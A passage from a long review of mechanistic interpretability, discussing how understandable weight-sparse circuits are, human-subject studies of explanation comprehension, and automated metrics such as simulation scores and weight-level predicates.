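| Brackets | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 from the parts left out of the description | Likely to be difficult |
| Variable type | 7 | 100 | May be difficult |

These are guesses from the counts, since the researchers report no attempt to read a circuit this way. Even for quotation marks, 32 of the 41 edges are outside the circuit, so someone who started from the weights would see all 41 and have to discover which nine belong together. The hand-read circuits offer the least evidence for the fifth ability.

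### Causal relevance and causal role

Switching a node off can show that it matters (its causal relevance) without showing what it does (its causal role). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and asks researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, then design an intervention whose result would differ if the component did something else.

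For example, suppose a researcher freezes the bracket circuit's depth channel and the model can no longer recognise nested lists. This result can't show whether the channel holds an exact count of open brackets or an average, because freezing it would cause the same failure in either case. Lengthening the list can distinguish the two, because extra tokens lower an average but leave a count unchanged. The model's errors on long lists are therefore evidence that the channel holds an average.

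The effect of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but that the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions, so the effect is larger than the silenced region's own contribution. The opposite can happen in language models. When researchers remove an attention head, later components partly compensate, which makes the head look less important than it is.

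A person can know each component's role without knowing how the roles depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call mechanistic organisation. When mice are preparing a movement, silencing the relevant motor area in one hemisphere disturbs its activity only briefly, but silencing the area in both hemispheres prevents the activity from recovering. It took both experiments to show that each side can restore the other.

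In the bracket circuit, attention in layers 2 and 3 writes to the same depth channel. Gao and colleagues tested whether layer 3 adds information of its own or only amplifies the signal from layer 2. Replacing what layer 3 writes there with a linear function of what layer 2 writes raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.0007 per token, while removing layer 3's contribution raised it by 0.004. Amplification therefore explains most of what layer 3 does to this channel, so the researchers left layer 3's contribution out of their description and strengthened layer 2's signal to compensate. They warn that merging nodes in this way can hide superposition when the nodes are not truly redundant. The merge also makes the algorithm a person understands simpler than the circuit that pruning found.

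### Small but opaque, large but clear

A small circuit can give a person some of these abilities without the others. In the earlier example of a neuron that computes 0.61a − 0.58b + 0.13c from three polysemantic channels, a person given the three values can calculate the output, and can change it by changing a. But they can't say what the neuron responds to, or predict what it will do on new text without first running the model to get a, b and c.

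*Evaluating Explanations* discusses an extreme version of this, in which the explanation of a network is a complete record of its calculations on an input. The record is accurate, testable and causal at every step, but the paper still considers it a poor explanation, mainly because it is so complex. However, the same record for a circuit with four edges is a single line and may be just as unenlightening, so the record of a large network lacks something besides brevity.

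A network that has memorised the capitals of 200 countries has a large circuit, but "it looks up the capital" explains it to most people. That explanation can be short because it relies on what the reader already knows. A reader who has lists of the countries and capitals but doesn't know how they match would need another log₂(200!), or about 1,245 bits, of information. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore defines the length of an explanation relative to background knowledge. The short explanation lets a geographer predict the network's answer wherever it is correct, but if the network has stored Sydney as the capital of Australia, the geographer would have to inspect that entry to find out.

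A third example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. It performs modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, 7 + 8 = 3 because the hours start again after 12. The network's activations make sense to a person who reads them as angles, but they look like a tangle of waves to anyone who expects digits and carrying.

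On a clock with 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. Adding the hours means adding the angles, and a network can do this by multiplying and adding cosines and sines:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

With A = 210° and B = 240°, the first line gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The remainder needs no separate step because angles repeat every 360°. To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate hour by the cosine of the difference between that hour's angle and A + B. The correct hour scores highest.

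Someone who knows these identities can state the whole algorithm in a few lines. Someone who doesn't could study the same weights for a long time without working out the algorithm, even though the edge count is the same for both people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this network as one case where a model has learned a real algorithm instead of memorising answers.

### One interpretation, many circuits

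Two models can also share an algorithm but have circuits of different sizes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier findings that larger Pythia models needed more components to name the right person in a sentence with two names, although the interpretation stayed the same. A person who understood the smallest of these circuits would already know the algorithm in the largest.

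Sun and Toneva look for a way to detect such cases without stating the interpretation. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible model, so they take samples. Given models A and B, they alter parts of A outside its circuit, which should produce a variant that works in the same way. They then test whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's than to B's. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. They repeat the test starting from B.

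If A and B work differently, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they work in the same way, this should happen about half the time. When p is the share of comparisons that a model's own variant wins, the score is

1 − |2p − 1|,

so p = 0.5 gives the maximum of 1, p = 0.8 gives 0.4, and p = 1 gives 0.

The researchers first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers that used six different algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and generated 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones, so the score also picked up broad similarity. On the two-name task, models averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2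 family, and 0.13 across the two. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found one mechanism in each family. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

The method could save a lot of work, since understanding a small model would be enough to understand a large one with the same interpretation. But a high score only means that two models probably work alike, and someone still has to find out how. The variants also depend on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so an unfaithful circuit could spoil the comparison.

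### Understandable to whom?

The trigonometry example suggests that whether a circuit is understandable depends on who is reading it. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds the same view of scientific theories. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*). Whether they can do this depends on their skills. Some physicists have relied on pictures and others on mechanisms, and de Regt finds no single quality that made theories intelligible throughout the history of physics. De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, add that a theory's intelligibility can change over time.

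This criterion fits circuits well. Anyone who knows that the bracket circuit takes an average can see without calculating that long lists will cause trouble, while a person who has only the weights has to calculate every case.

De Regt goes further and separates understanding from truth. In *Scientific understanding truth or dare* he identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system behaves, and makes the theory's intelligibility the crucial condition. The book's reviewer objects that a just-so story might be intelligible, consistent and in line with the data, and sees little reason to count it as understanding. This objection matters for interpretability because pruning can produce a readable circuit that works differently from the model.

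Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule such stories out by definition. For them, a good explanation of a network has "explanatory faithfulness", which means that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, so matching outputs isn't enough. The disagreement matters less in practice if the predictions include the effects of interventions. Someone who believes that the bracket circuit keeps an exact count will correctly predict what the model does on ordinary lists, but not on long lists or when a researcher changes the depth channel. Testing the fourth ability therefore exposes many false explanations that testing the third might miss.

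Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with de Regt that the best explanation depends on the person, because people have different concepts and aims. An explanation that suits one reader may be useless to another who has different concepts, and someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee the model's safety. A test can still show whether an explanation works for a given reader and aim, so understanding is not a matter of taste.

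*Evaluating Explanations* deals with the choice between rival explanations, which is a real problem. It reports that two research groups explained how the same model performs an algorithmic task, and that both explanations seemed valid although their mechanisms contradicted each other. The paper proposes a list of explanatory virtues, qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and regards three as the most important. Simplicity is one. Fruitfulness, the second, means success on data that nobody had when they formed the explanation. The third is that an explanation should be hard to vary, so that no small edit to it improves

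log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity.

The bracket account does well on the last two. It led to new findings, and replacing "average" with "count" would make it fit the long lists worse and leave it about as complex. The paper is more critical of circuits in general, because researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, pay little attention to parts that several tasks share, and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Understanding the quotation-mark circuit therefore helps little with understanding the next one.

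Some networks may have no explanation that any person could use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that mechanistic interpretability rests on a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. But Gao and colleagues write that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### The feeling of understanding

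A person who reads a circuit may also be wrong about how well they understand it. Ylikoski describes experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, published in 2002, on what they called an illusion of explanatory depth. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood devices and systems. They then had to explain in detail how they worked, answer questions that experts consider central, and read an expert's explanation. After each stage, they rated their original understanding again. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, so the problem seems specific to explanations.

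Two of the causes that Keil suggests apply to circuit diagrams. People may credit themselves with knowledge that is really in the object in front of them, and a diagram's arrows and labels contain a lot of information. They may also understand what a part is for and assume that they know how it works. For example, a reader who accepts the label "list depth" may never ask whether the channel holds a count or an average.

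Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the same illusion. They have the same minds as everyone else, and journals ask for detail about data and methods but give little guidance on explanations. Scientists also have no expert answer to compare their explanations with, as participants did at the end of Keil's experiments, and neither do people studying circuits. But interpretability researchers have the advantage of being able to rerun a network exactly and intervene on any part of it. Anyone who feels that they understand a circuit can write down what the model will do on a new prompt, or after a change to one node, and find out within seconds whether they were right.

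## Testing understanding with people

A person can find out how well they understand one circuit by checking their predictions. To learn whether smaller circuits are generally easier to understand, researchers need experiments in which many people work with explanations of different sizes. Researchers have run such experiments with small models, including rules, decision trees and regressions. Other experiments test how well people understand single units inside large networks.

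The most direct design is forward simulation, in which participants use an explanation to predict the model's output. Some experiments add a counterfactual question, in which participants predict whether changing one part of the input would change the output.

Forced choice and intruder detection test whether people can tell what a unit responds to. In forced choice, participants study some inputs that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new inputs activates it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In intruder detection, they see several examples that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and look for the odd one out. With five examples in total, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Neither design tests whether the rest of the network uses the unit.

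Researchers can also ask participants to rate how clear an explanation is. Ratings are easy to collect, but people tend to overestimate how well they understand explanations, so a high rating is weak evidence of understanding unless the same people also do well on a test.

### Rules, trees and regressions

Edge count is one of many measures that use an explanation's size to estimate how hard it is to understand. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists tree depth, the number of rules in a rule set, and the number of nodes and edges in a graph. It states that smaller explanations are generally easier to understand.

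Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how well people could use short sets of if-then rules. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to say what the rules recommended, whether a given recommendation fit the rules, and whether the answer would change if one observation changed. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied their length, the number of new concepts, and how often each condition appeared. A new concept was a named or repeated combination of conditions. For example, an alien might count as "restless" whenever it was tired and either cold or hungry.

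They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. The table gives the average number of extra seconds people took to answer correctly with each addition.

| Addition to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
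| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts clearly slowed people down in both settings. By the researchers' strict test, longer rules had a significant effect in only one setting, and repeated conditions had one in neither. A new concept took about as long to process as five or six extra lines. Part of this difference may come from the design, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Similarly, an edge in a circuit takes more effort if the reader has to follow it than if the reader can ignore it, but counting edges gives both the same weight.

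People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions was written out in full than when it was defined under a name and referred to by that name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. This is a reason for caution about labels such as "list depth" in a circuit diagram, since readers have to learn each label. But the names in the experiment were new to everyone, and each appeared only twice after its definition. A familiar name, or one that appears many times, might save readers more effort than it adds.

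None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second, so the researchers think people handled harder rules by taking longer. The kind of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were roughly a fifth of those for a simulation question. Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times, but this may be partly because participants earned a fixed fee and so made more per hour on quick questions.

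Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny neural network. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Each participant worked through all three models. For the regression and the network, a form listed every multiplication and addition, with blanks for the results. Participants then had to give the model's answer for a slightly changed input. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. All answers were yes or no, so someone guessing would get each task right half the time and both tasks right a quarter of the time.

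| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the neural network, 60 per cent is better than guessing, but 54 per cent is not distinguishable from guessing. So some people could carry out the network's calculations without being able to say what a small change would do. This supports the earlier point that simulating a circuit step by step is different from understanding it. But the format may have made the gap larger, because a tree diagram shows the new path at a glance, while the other two models require new arithmetic.

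Slack and colleagues measured size by counting the operations a model performs on an input. In one of their trees, an input on a short path needs 17 operations and one on a long path needs 32. People took longer as the count rose, but accuracy fell clearly only for trees. The other two types of model covered narrower ranges of sizes, which could hide an effect. The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty could come from the type of model instead of its size.

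Most of the circuits in Gao and colleagues' paper are larger than anything in the experiments on rules and trees, with hundreds or thousands of edges that each stand for at least one multiplication. Nobody could get far working through such a circuit by hand, so a person who understands it must have found a way to group its parts. Those experiments provide little evidence of how people do this.

### Seeing the model and catching its mistakes

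In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the size of a model independently of whether people could see inside it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, every version of the model gave the same rounded prediction, so any differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

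The visible two-feature model was simple enough to use by hand. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw it predicted its output much better than the other groups did. The reported test statistics imply a difference of 0.9 to 1 standard deviations in participants' average errors.

The benefit of seeing the coefficients depended on the model's size. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments. They suspect that the extra numbers overwhelmed people. This is some of the best evidence that size matters for comprehension, although even the larger model had only eight terms.

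Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use the model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions. Those who saw the small, transparent model followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its coefficients.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice a large mistake. They invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-feature model valued at

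3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The model would have predicted $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. Someone who knows the formula can see that it gives bathrooms too much weight. Yet people who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who didn't. The effect appeared in three of the four experiments and was fairly small, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations by the reported statistics.

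The effect was absent in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of a model can distract people from the case they are judging. This can happen even with a small model, since the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model.

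The researchers designed the unusual apartments by looking at the coefficients and working out where the model would fail, so these results don't show that transparency is useless for finding mistakes. The researchers had plenty of time and a reason to look for failures, whereas the participants were members of the public trying to estimate a price. People who study circuits are more like the researchers. But for them too, good performance on forward simulation doesn't guarantee good performance on another task.

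### Simplicity and correctness

In most of these experiments the explanation was the model itself, so it was correct at every size. But a circuit from a neural network leaves out most of the model. If a smaller circuit is also less faithful, comparing it with a larger one can't show whether size or faithfulness affected people's understanding.

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) measures how much accuracy a description of a model loses when it is simplified. It starts with equations that models learned for financial decisions and simplifies them in stages, first removing weak features, then keeping only the direction of each effect, and finally reducing them to scorecards and simple tallies. At each stage it measures predictive performance, agreement with the original equation, and how people perceive the result. Removing weak features caused almost no loss of accuracy. But a simpler rule could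 still classify cases well without reproducing the original model's decisions, much as a pruned circuit can do a task by a different method from the full network. People who learned such a rule could use it to classify cases, but they would misunderstand the model.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the correctness of explanations. Participants tried to predict how a model would classify artificial time series, using explanations that highlighted the parts of each series that supposedly mattered. The researchers had set the true rule, so they could make the highlighting wrong by a controlled amount. A moderate loss of correctness lowered people's accuracy, but further losses made little difference, and fully correct explanations did not ensure high accuracy. The result may not extend to other kinds of explanation, such as circuits, which are very different from highlighted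 time series. Still, it means that faithfulness and understanding need separate tests.

*Clarity* (2026) instead asked people to judge whether an image classifier's prediction was right. The classifiers first identify concepts, such as a pattern of plumage, and then use these to choose a class. Participants saw up to 70 of a model's most active concepts, coloured by whether they supported or opposed its prediction. A short list isn't enough for this task, because people may have trouble judging the prediction if the listed concepts are wrong for the image.

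### Single units inside networks

Experiments on network internals have mostly tested units one at a time. The largest, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image classifiers. In each forced-choice trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit.

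In the experiment, larger models did not have clearer units. There had been some reason to expect that they would, since a model with more units does not have to store as many features in each. Participants chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the comparison.

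The 80 per cent accuracy also depended on an easy test, in which the new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activity. When the researchers repeated the test for two of the models, accuracy dropped steeply even with slightly less extreme photographs. So the participants had learned what activates a unit most, but much less about how it responds to other images. Someone who labels a circuit's node after looking only at the prompts that activate it most could likewise learn much less about how it responds to other prompts.

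Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether people better understood units that were active on fewer images, and found no meaningful relationship. This result is relevant to the work of Gao and colleagues, who treat sparse activity as closely related to feature quality. However, it is only indirect evidence about weight-sparse models, because all nine classifiers were ordinary ones and the units differed in many ways besides sparsity.

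In some trials, the researchers replaced the example photographs with artificial images that an algorithm had adjusted to activate the unit as strongly as possible. For every model, these images helped people less than real photographs did, and on the harder test, people who saw them scored close to chance. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) present a method for generating artificial images that cause activity similar to that caused by real ones. They report that the resulting images make it easier to understand what a neuron encodes, based partly on a study with human participants.

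Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with experiments like these would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automated measures and check them against human answers. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel presented a workshop paper on measuring interpretability at scale without humans.

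*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), also describes measures that a program can compute. For each neuron, the method collects the image patches that activate it most and passes them to a separate model, such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. Patches with similar content get similar vectors. Dreyer and colleagues use these vectors to calculate how clear a neuron's concept is, whether the neuron responds to several concepts, and whether other neurons duplicate it. The scores can be compared across whole networks, but they use similarity as computed by CLIP instead of as judged by a person, so their value depends on how well the two agree. The calculation also starts from the most activating patches, which were the easy cases for Zimmermann and colleagues' participants.

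For language models, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used intruder detection in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They tested 56 latents of sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters. Each question showed five short texts. Four activated the latent and had the relevant tokens highlighted. In the fifth, the intruder, random tokens were highlighted.

Human accuracy averaged 65 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and rose to 78 per cent when the four examples activated the latent most strongly. A third of the latents scored above 80 per cent, but one in seven scored below 30 per cent and so were barely recognisable. A language model that took the same test ranked the latents much as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.85.

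The main weakness is that Paulo and Belrose did the human tests themselves, so the results come from people who already knew a lot about latents. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two human raters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87, but they answered only three to five questions per latent. A study with outside participants might find lower accuracy.

Intruder detection doesn't require anyone to put a latent's meaning into words. Paulo and Belrose consider this an advantage, since a person may recognise a pattern that is hard to describe. But it also means people can pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose a latent detects text inside double quotation marks and all four examples happen to be Python code, while the intruder is a recipe. Anyone can spot the recipe without noticing the quotation marks. A stricter version would use an intruder that differs from the other examples only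 in the feature under test, such as the same line of code with single quotation marks.

A person who scores perfectly on every unit recognises the parts of a circuit but may not know how they combine.

### An experiment on circuits

We found no controlled studies in which people use weight-sparse circuits. To test the claim behind the edge count, a study would have to vary a circuit's size while holding its faithfulness fixed. Comparing circuits from a sparse and a dense model wouldn't be enough, because the models may make different mistakes and their circuits may differ in faithfulness.

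Researchers could instead make different versions of one network that all compute the same function. For example, a neuron that reads two channels and writes to one has three edges. Two copies of that neuron, each with half the original output weight, have the same combined effect on every input but use six edges. A circuit faithful to the first version has an equally faithful counterpart in the second.

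A similar trick can change what the channels mean. In the circuit for closing quotation marks, the detector (d + s) and the classifier (d − s) both read the single-mark channel s and the double-mark channel d. Researchers could replace the two channels with the mixtures

u = 0.8s + 0.6d and v = 0.8d − 0.6s.

The detector would then compute 1.4u + 0.2v and the classifier 1.4v − 0.2u. Each neuron still reads two channels, and the outputs stay the same if the weights that write to the channels change to match. But neither channel now represents a single kind of mark. The mixing adds a few edges where earlier parts write to the channels. The researchers could balance these edges by adding copies to the unmixed version.

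Combining the two changes gives four versions of the circuit: small or large, with clear or mixed channels. Each participant would study one version. If edge count is a good proxy for understandability, people should do worse with the larger circuits even when the channels are clear. If having a recognisable meaning for each part matters more, mixed channels should lower performance more than extra edges do.

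Testing with copied neurons would probably understate how much size hinders understanding, since a reader who notices the repetition can treat two neurons as one. The study would therefore also need larger circuits whose parts differ. Researchers could build small networks by hand that take more steps to reach the same output, and would then know the true mechanism of each.

The choice of test questions is just as important. Someone who knows Python can predict that a model will close a string correctly without looking at its circuit. If the model is right on 90 of 100 prompts, a participant who always gives the correct Python scores 90 per cent. Lage and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about fictional aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A circuit study could avoid it by making half of the prompts ones the model gets wrong, such as the long lists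 that cause errors in the bracket circuit. A control group that isn't shown the circuit would show how well people do from general knowledge and guesswork.

Participants should also predict the effects of interventions, such as what the model will write if a researcher sets one channel to its value for a single quotation mark. The study should record time as well as accuracy, because in the experiment with aliens the size of the rules affected only the time people took. Participants could also rate how well they understand each circuit, to show whether they overestimate their understanding of small ones.

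The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. By the usual formula, a study needs about 63 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, like the smallest effect on catching the apartment model's mistake, it needs about 390 per group. A study with four groups would need roughly 250 people to detect the larger difference and 1,570 to detect the smaller one.

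It would be hard to find that many people who can read a circuit. Even Gao and colleagues took about a day to read one, and few people have their training. Researchers could teach members of the public to read very small circuits, but the results might not apply to circuits with hundreds of edges. They could instead recruit a few dozen specialists and give each one several circuits of different sizes and for different tasks, in random order. Comparing each specialist's results across circuits would remove much of the variation between people, so the study would need fewer participants.

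## Language models as judges of understandability

Experiments with people are too slow and expensive to cover a whole network. A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have language models both write the explanations and test them. They call the test result an automated interpretability score.

Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has four steps:

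1. Run the network on a large body of text and collect passages that strongly activate the unit.
2. Have a language model read those passages and write a short description of what activates the unit.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and have it predict the unit's activation at every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

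Suppose a unit's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A description that leads the model to predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 gets a correlation of 0.97, while one that leads it to predict 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 gets zero. The correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so predicting 1 instead of 10 on the third token would also give 0.97.

This version, called simulation, takes a lot of computation because the model must make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) added two tests that take less. In detection, the model reads the description and a passage, and judges whether the unit is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens fit the description. If the description is "double quotation marks" and the only marked token is "hello", the answer should be no. Many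 studies score these tests by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passages that activate the unit and on passages that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.

A low score can have several causes. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, object that the method confuses how interpretable a unit is with how well a language model writes explanations. The choice of text also matters. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that publishes labels for the internal parts of open models, labelled the neurons and residual channels of OpenAI's weight-sparse model. Its special explainer for Python code gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Neuronpedia also had to simplify its sample code. Ordinary code contains comments and names with words that were not in the model's training data, so the passages that activated units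 most strongly made no sense. These changes made the units look more interpretable, although the units themselves stayed the same.

### When a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim make the closest attempt at a metric of how understandable weight-sparse models are to humans. They try to describe when a single weight matters.

The researchers run the model twice on the same text, once intact and once with one weight set to zero, and measure how much the predictions differ at each token. They show a language model the tokens that account for 90 per cent of the total difference, with up to eight tokens of context on either side. The language model writes a short Python function, or predicate, that should be true wherever the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the predicate is true if the current token is "import" or "from". The language model writes 100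 candidates for each weight, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score.

To score a predicate f, they measure the model's average loss in four conditions:

- L_on, with the weight in place everywhere;
- L_off, with the weight set to zero everywhere;
- L_f, with the weight in place only where f is true;
- L_not-f, with the weight in place only where f is false.

They then calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_on) / (L_off − L_on)

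inverse = 1 − (L_not-f − L_on) / (L_off − L_on)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse).

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the predicate is true brings the loss down to 2.002, and restoring it only where the predicate is false brings it down to 2.009. Recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8, inverse is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1, and the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is 0.8. The predicate picks out the places where the weight has most of its effect on the loss. Recovery and inverse need not add up to 1, because attention can carry the weight's effect at one token to later tokens.

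A weight counts as interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all tokens. Without this limit, a predicate that was true everywhere would have a recovery of 1, an inverse of 0 and a perfect score, although a reader would learn nothing from it. The limit also keeps random predicates from passing, because under it they should score at most about 0.5. For example, a predicate that is true at a random 40 per cent of tokens recovers about 40 per cent of the effect and leaves about 60 per cent for the other tokens, so it scores about 0.4.

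A predicate might fit quirks of the text it came from, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also scored each one on new text. In their strictest test, which used ten new samples, a weight passed only if its average score was at least 0.75 and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed, based on samples from the layers of neurons.

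| Model | Original text | One new sample | Ten new samples ("robust") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31 per cent of a sparse transformer's weights have a single short description that identifies what they are for. The abstract doesn't specify the measure, and the range matches none of the columns. The conference abstract for the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which matches the results on one new sample. The robust rates are safer to use, because many weights that passed once did not pass reliably.

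Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, since they have the same architecture and the same kind of training text. The sparse one has about six times the robust rate of the dense one. This is evidence for weight-sparse training that doesn't depend on counting edges. The dense model may still be explainable, because a single weight may be the wrong unit for explaining it. Few weights in the dense models have much effect on their own, and the test works poorly on weights whose effects are so small that numerical noise dominates. Among the sparse models' high-impact weights, about a quarter passed the robust test.

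Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that weights of exactly zero need no explanation, and conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models are explained. This is true, but it follows from sparsity alone. If 99 per cent of a model's weights are zero and 15 per cent of the rest are interpretable, the total is 99.15 per cent, but it would be 99 per cent even if none of the nonzero weights were interpretable.

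The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the predicates. They varied by up to about 30 percentage points across four language models, although the four networks always ranked in the same order. Whether a weight passes also depends on which tokens the predicates can use. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit helps to stop the model from closing a string too early. Its best predicate clearly failed, scoring −0.98, when predicates could use only the current token, but passed with 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. Python predicates over nearby tokens still can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method will miss some weights that a person could describe.

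Looking at single weights can reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron leaves out. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron looks like a detector for verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its input weights respond to these verbs, but others lower its activation on verbs of thought, such as "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. In Gao and colleagues' model, a neuron that detects numbers has separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

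A predicate describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes, as the researchers acknowledge. In the circuit for closing quotation marks, the weights that carry the double-mark signal into the detector and the classifier could both have the predicate "the token is a double quotation mark". Someone who had only the predicates would not know that the detector and the classifier do different things.

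### Descriptions of untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of learned structure should score it much lower than a trained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers with the same mean and spread. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test.

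For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models such as Pythia-70m, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. The scores still carried some information, because they fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared.

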